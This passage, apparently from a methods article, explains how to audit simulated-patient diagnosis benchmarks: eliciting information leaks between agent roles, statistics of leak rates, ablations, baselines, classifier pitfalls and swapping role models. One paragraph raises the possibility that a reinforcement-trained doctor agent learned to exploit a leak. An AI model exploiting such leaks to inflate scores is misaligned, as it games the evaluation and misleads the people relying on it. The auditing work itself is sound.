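Next, the auditor should ask for those facts directly, testing every role that can reply. The auditor can ask the patient agent for test results and the measurement agent for the diagnosis, and send the controller badly formed orders to see whether its error messages differ between cases. Each question should start a new conversation, so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

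To tell a leak from a lucky guess, the auditor can make two versions of the record that differ only in facts hidden from the patient agent. In one version the invented patient's CT shows a clot, and in the other it is clear and nobody has prescribed apixaban. The auditor asks the patient agent "What did your scan show?" 100 times in each version.

If the patient agent reports a clot 30 times in the first version and 28 times in the second, it is probably guessing. If the counts are 43 and 0, the real result is influencing the answers, even if the patient agent's prompt contains no CT report. A self-check that blocks only false results would produce this pattern. The test can expose a leak anywhere between the record and the doctor agent, but only for the facts the auditor changed.

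### How certain a leak rate is

Chen and colleagues' stress test gives a convenient example. With both safeguards in place, their program flagged 5.7% of 600 answers, or 34, as suspected disclosures. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in such a percentage. For a rate *p* in *n* answers, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

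where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 34/600 and *n* = 600, the interval runs from about 4.1% to 7.8%.

That is too narrow because the formula assumes 600 independent answers, while the experiment asked six questions about each of 100 cases. If one case has a stray test result in the patient's history, several of its answers may leak. The usual correction divides the number of answers by

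1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of answers per case and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The published results don't give ρ. If it were 0.3, the 600 answers would be worth 240 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 3.4–9.4%. If it were 1, they would be worth only 100, and the interval would be 2.6–12.0%.

A low rate per answer can still mean frequent leaks per consultation. If a doctor agent asked ten such improper questions and each had an independent 5.7% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one would be

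1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁰ = 44%.

The chance of a leak also depends on whether leaks cluster by case. If each case leaked on either every question or none, the chance over ten questions would be 5.7%, the same as for one. Ordinary doctor agents ask far fewer improper questions, so neither figure estimates how often a normal run contains a leak.

Finding no leaks doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate were 3%, 100 independent answers would contain no leaks about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. When a test finds no leaks, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence, so an auditor who wants to rule out a rate above 1% needs about 300 independent trials without a leak.

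The same reasoning applies to the MIRA audit by Ferber and colleagues, which found no leaks in 933 conversations. The upper limit of 0.4% on the leak rate assumes that all the conversations are independent. If leaks depended entirely on the patient's record, there would be only 311 independent trials, one per patient, and the limit would be 1.2%. The 880 adversarial answers came from 80 cases, and treating each case as one trial raises the limit from 0.4% to 4.5%. The real limits probably lie between these extremes, because leaks also depend on how a question is worded.

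Labelling errors, which are likely with a word search like ClinVerse's, can shift the rate itself. If an auditor has a person check a sample, the corrected rate is

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the search flags 4% of harmless answers and catches 80% of real leaks, a flagged share of 5.7% implies a true leak rate of (5.7 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4), or 2.2%. If it flags 1% of harmless answers and catches 50% of real leaks, the same 5.7% implies 9.6%. Nobody has published these two rates for ClinVerse, and testing more answers would not make up for not knowing them.

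### Switching off the measurement agent

This test measures how much the doctor agent's score depends on ordering tests. The auditor runs the same cases twice, once normally and once with the measurement agent giving the same refusal to every order. Refused orders should not count toward the turn limit, or the doctor agent will also lose turns it could use for questions.

A large fall in accuracy shows that the doctor agent uses the test results. A small fall may mean that another role supplies them, that the history and opening text are enough, or that the doctor agent ignores test results.

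Lingshu-32B's results in ClinVerse approximate this test. The model obtained 0.58% of the recorded tests and still named the right broad category in 28.2% of cases. It collected 28.8% of the patient's undisclosed information by weight, the third-highest share of the nine models in the main comparison. The history and opening text may have been enough for a broad diagnosis, although a leak through either would produce the same score. The model could also have ordered physical examinations, which the 0.58% figure doesn't include.

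Lingshu does seem to make some use of results. When Chen and colleagues gave it the full information, its accuracy rose to 35.2% on the broad category and from 11.6% to 22.6% on the specific diagnosis. Some of that gain may have come from the rest of the patient's history, which the full version also included.

HindAudit's 14B agent is a clearer case because there was no patient agent to leak information. Zhu and colleagues gave the 14B agent only the patient's sex and chief complaint and let it order up to five laboratory panels. It was right in 20.7% of cases with real results and 19.6% with no results (95% interval for the difference, −1.5 to 3.2 points). It ordered about three panels per case but made little use of the results.

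The cases were partly responsible, because doctors usually diagnose many of the 50 disease groups with a scan or procedure that this agent could not order. A stronger 32B agent gained 1.9 points from real results across all cases and 4.0 points in the eight groups that doctors can usually diagnose from the panels. The 14B agent gained 1.7 points in those groups, with an interval from −2.3 to 6.3. An auditor should therefore analyze separately the cases where the tests ought to matter.

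Three follow-up checks help to tell the explanations apart:

- Search the transcripts from the runs without a measurement agent for test results. Any result there is either a leak or a fabricated finding, because no role could properly have supplied it.
- Give a strong model the opening text and the patient's permitted facts, without any tests. If it diagnoses most cases, the history is enough.
- Return another patient's results in place of the right ones. If accuracy still doesn't change, the doctor agent is probably ignoring them.

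The test also needs many cases. Zhu and colleagues used 721, which gave a margin of error of about 2.4 points on either side. With 100 cases, the same method would give a margin of about 6 points, so a fall of three or four points would be within that margin.

### Comparing with the least and the most information

An interactive score is easier to interpret between two other scores from the same doctor agent. For the lower one, the agent diagnoses from the opening text alone. For the upper one, it receives every permitted fact and test result at once. If these scores are *O* and *F*, and the interactive score is *I*, the share of the possible gain that the agent achieved is

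(*I* − *O*) ÷ (*F* − *O*).

For example, if an agent scores 20% from the opening text alone, 44% interactively and 50% with full information, interaction gains it 24 of the possible 30 points, or 80%. If it had scored 40% from the opening text, interaction would have added only four points.

The upper score also gives a rough idea of how much leaked findings could raise a model's score. GPT-5.6-Luna named the right broad category in 40.4% of ClinVerse consultations and in 48.0% of cases when given full information. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 26.0% and 35.0%. Leaking every remaining finding would add about eight or nine points for these models, unless the longer text confused them. Leaking the diagnosis itself could add far more.

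An interactive score close to *F* is a reason to check the transcripts. After reinforcement learning in ClinVerse, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B reached 16.6% on the specific diagnosis, while the original model scored 17.5% with full information. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign of effective training. The result could come from better diagnostic reasoning or from a leak that the agent learned to exploit. Running the trained model with full information would show how much missing information still lowered its score.

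Some scores also need a baseline that ignores the patient. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested an AI interviewer on simulated psychiatric patients with symptom profiles from real people. The interviewer matched 96–98% of the symptoms in the profile. But the patients lacked only 18.8% of the symptoms, so an agent that reported every symptom as present would match 81% without asking a question. A score of 97% is therefore (97 − 81) ÷ (100 − 81), or 84%, of the possible gain over that baseline.

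### Two mistakes when auditing text

An auditor can also train a simple text classifier to predict the diagnosis from the opening text, which takes little effort and can reveal clues that people overlook. Zhu and colleagues describe two mistakes they made with such classifiers.

Replacing each diagnosis term with a placeholder raised the classifier's accuracy on the summaries from 49.1% to 52.5%, although it should have made the diagnosis harder to predict. Deleting the terms instead gave an accuracy of 49.5%. The discharge histories showed the same pattern, with 55.9% for the original text, 57.4% with placeholders and 55.8% after deletion.

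The likely reason is that placeholders preserve the number and position of the hidden words. If doctors tend to name pulmonary embolism three times in a history and chest pain once, three placeholders suggest pulmonary embolism. Choosing between placeholders and deletion made little difference for the two language models that Zhu and colleagues checked, but a trained classifier can use the placeholder as another informative word, so deletion is safer for an audit.

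The other mistake explains why their registered test of the summaries failed. They had compared the raw probabilities from two classifiers, one trained on summaries and the other on chief complaints. The summary classifier put the right diagnosis group first in 49.1% of cases, compared with 35.7% for the complaint classifier. But the average probabilities the two classifiers gave the right group were almost the same, 0.192 and 0.190, which suggested that the summaries revealed nothing extra.

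For example, suppose two classifiers both give the right group an average probability of 40%. Classifier A gives it 40% in every case and every other group less, so it is always right. Classifier B gives it 80% in half the cases and zero in the rest, so it is right half the time.

The summary classifier resembled A. Its top choice had an average probability of 25.2% but was right 49.1% of the time. The complaint classifier was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often it was right. Its top choice had an average probability of 29.4% and was right 35.7% of the time.

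Zhu and colleagues corrected this afterwards with temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence without changing the order of its choices. If *s*ᵢ is the classifier's score for group *i*, the adjusted probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*).

A value of *T* below 1 makes the classifier more confident. Fitting *T* on separate cases gave 0.56 for the summaries and 0.86 for the complaints. The average probability for the right group then became 0.352 for the summaries and 0.221 for the complaints, revealing a difference that had been hidden.

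Comparing accuracy would have been enough to notice the problem. Another option is a proper scoring rule, on which a classifier gets its best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. One such rule is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the right group and lower is better. The summaries scored better on this rule even before the adjustment, at 2.12 against 2.41.

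### Swapping the model behind a role

The last test measures how much the score depends on the simulator by changing the model that plays one role and keeping the cases, the other roles and the doctor agent the same. In the 2024 preprint of AgentClinic, GPT-4 as the doctor agent scored 52% with its usual patient model, and 48% and 46% with two others. These models are old, but a reader still couldn't tell from a single score that the choice of patient model affected it.

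The six-point range could also be partly due to chance. Even if each score covered all 215 cases, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores would be about 4.8 points. Using the same cases for each patient model makes the comparison more precise, as long as the auditor compares the results case by case.

In *PULSE-CARE*, Dutta, Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited evaluations that use simulated patients. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, agents' scores changed substantially with the patient simulator, so a score holds only for the simulator that produced it. *KlinikeBench* (2026) found that changing the patient model shifted scores but broadly preserved the ranking of doctor agents, and GPT-6 Astra still ranked first when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient. These findings are compatible because every doctor agent's score can drop by a few points without changing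 the ranking. However, each *KlinikeBench* score in this comparison covers only 50 tasks, so at an accuracy of 50% it would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Changing the patient model requires new consultations, which would differ somewhat even if the model stayed the same. An auditor should therefore run the original simulator several times to measure the normal variation. In ClinVerse, the standard deviation between runs of 100 cases was 1.1 points for GPT-4o-mini on the broad category but 8.3 points for the small medical model HealthGPT-Pro-8B. A five-point change after a swap would therefore be notable for GPT-4o-mini but not for HealthGPT-Pro-8B.

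Judges are easier to compare because they can score the same saved transcripts. *KlinikeBench* had several models judge the same transcripts for whether the doctor agent had asked the necessary questions. Every judge ranked GPT-6 Astra first or tied for first except Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first. Variation between consultations could not have caused this difference.

A score may be higher with one patient model because that model leaks, or because it answers more clearly while another forgets facts or misunderstands questions. The auditor should therefore repeat the tracing test for each patient model and compare the leak shares as well as the scores. *PatientSim*, a simulator with adjustable patient personalities, compared eight language models in the patient's role for factual accuracy and consistency with the assigned personality. Such comparisons help identify a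 replacement that can play the role, but they don't measure leaks.

The information given to a role can matter even more than the model. In *The Average Patient*, the interviewer placed 42–61% of patients given a real symptom profile in the right band of depression severity, but only 20–26% of patients told just how severe their depression was. It rated nearly all the patients in this second group with mild to moderately severe depression as more severe than their assigned band. Those patients may have exaggerated their symptoms, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the interviewer was worse. An auditor who swaps the patient model should therefore keep the patient's facts and prompt the same.

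### What a benchmark paper should report

A reader can judge a role split only if the paper describes it in enough detail. The table gives a reasonable minimum.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Role split | The facts each role holds, the history it sees, and one complete case sorted fact by fact |
| Models and prompts | The exact model and full prompt for every role, including any self-check |
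| Leaks in ordinary runs | The leak share, the share of runs with a leak, and the correct diagnoses that followed one |
| Leaks under direct questioning | The number of leaks, answers and cases, with an interval that allows for clustering |
| Labelling | The definition of a leak, who or what applied it, and its error rates on a checked sample |
| Fabricated findings | A separate count for each role |
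| Baselines | Scores from the opening text alone, without the measurement agent, and with full information |
| Generated results | How many results the simulator invented, and how informative they are compared with real ones |
| Swaps | Scores and leak shares with at least one other patient model, and the normal variation between runs |

Zhu and colleagues recommend registering an audit before running it. For leaks, the rule for passing could require the upper limit of the interval to be below 1%. A designer who fixes the leak after a failed test should report the failure and test again with new questions and cases, because a prompt adjusted to block the original questions may still leak when someone words them differently.
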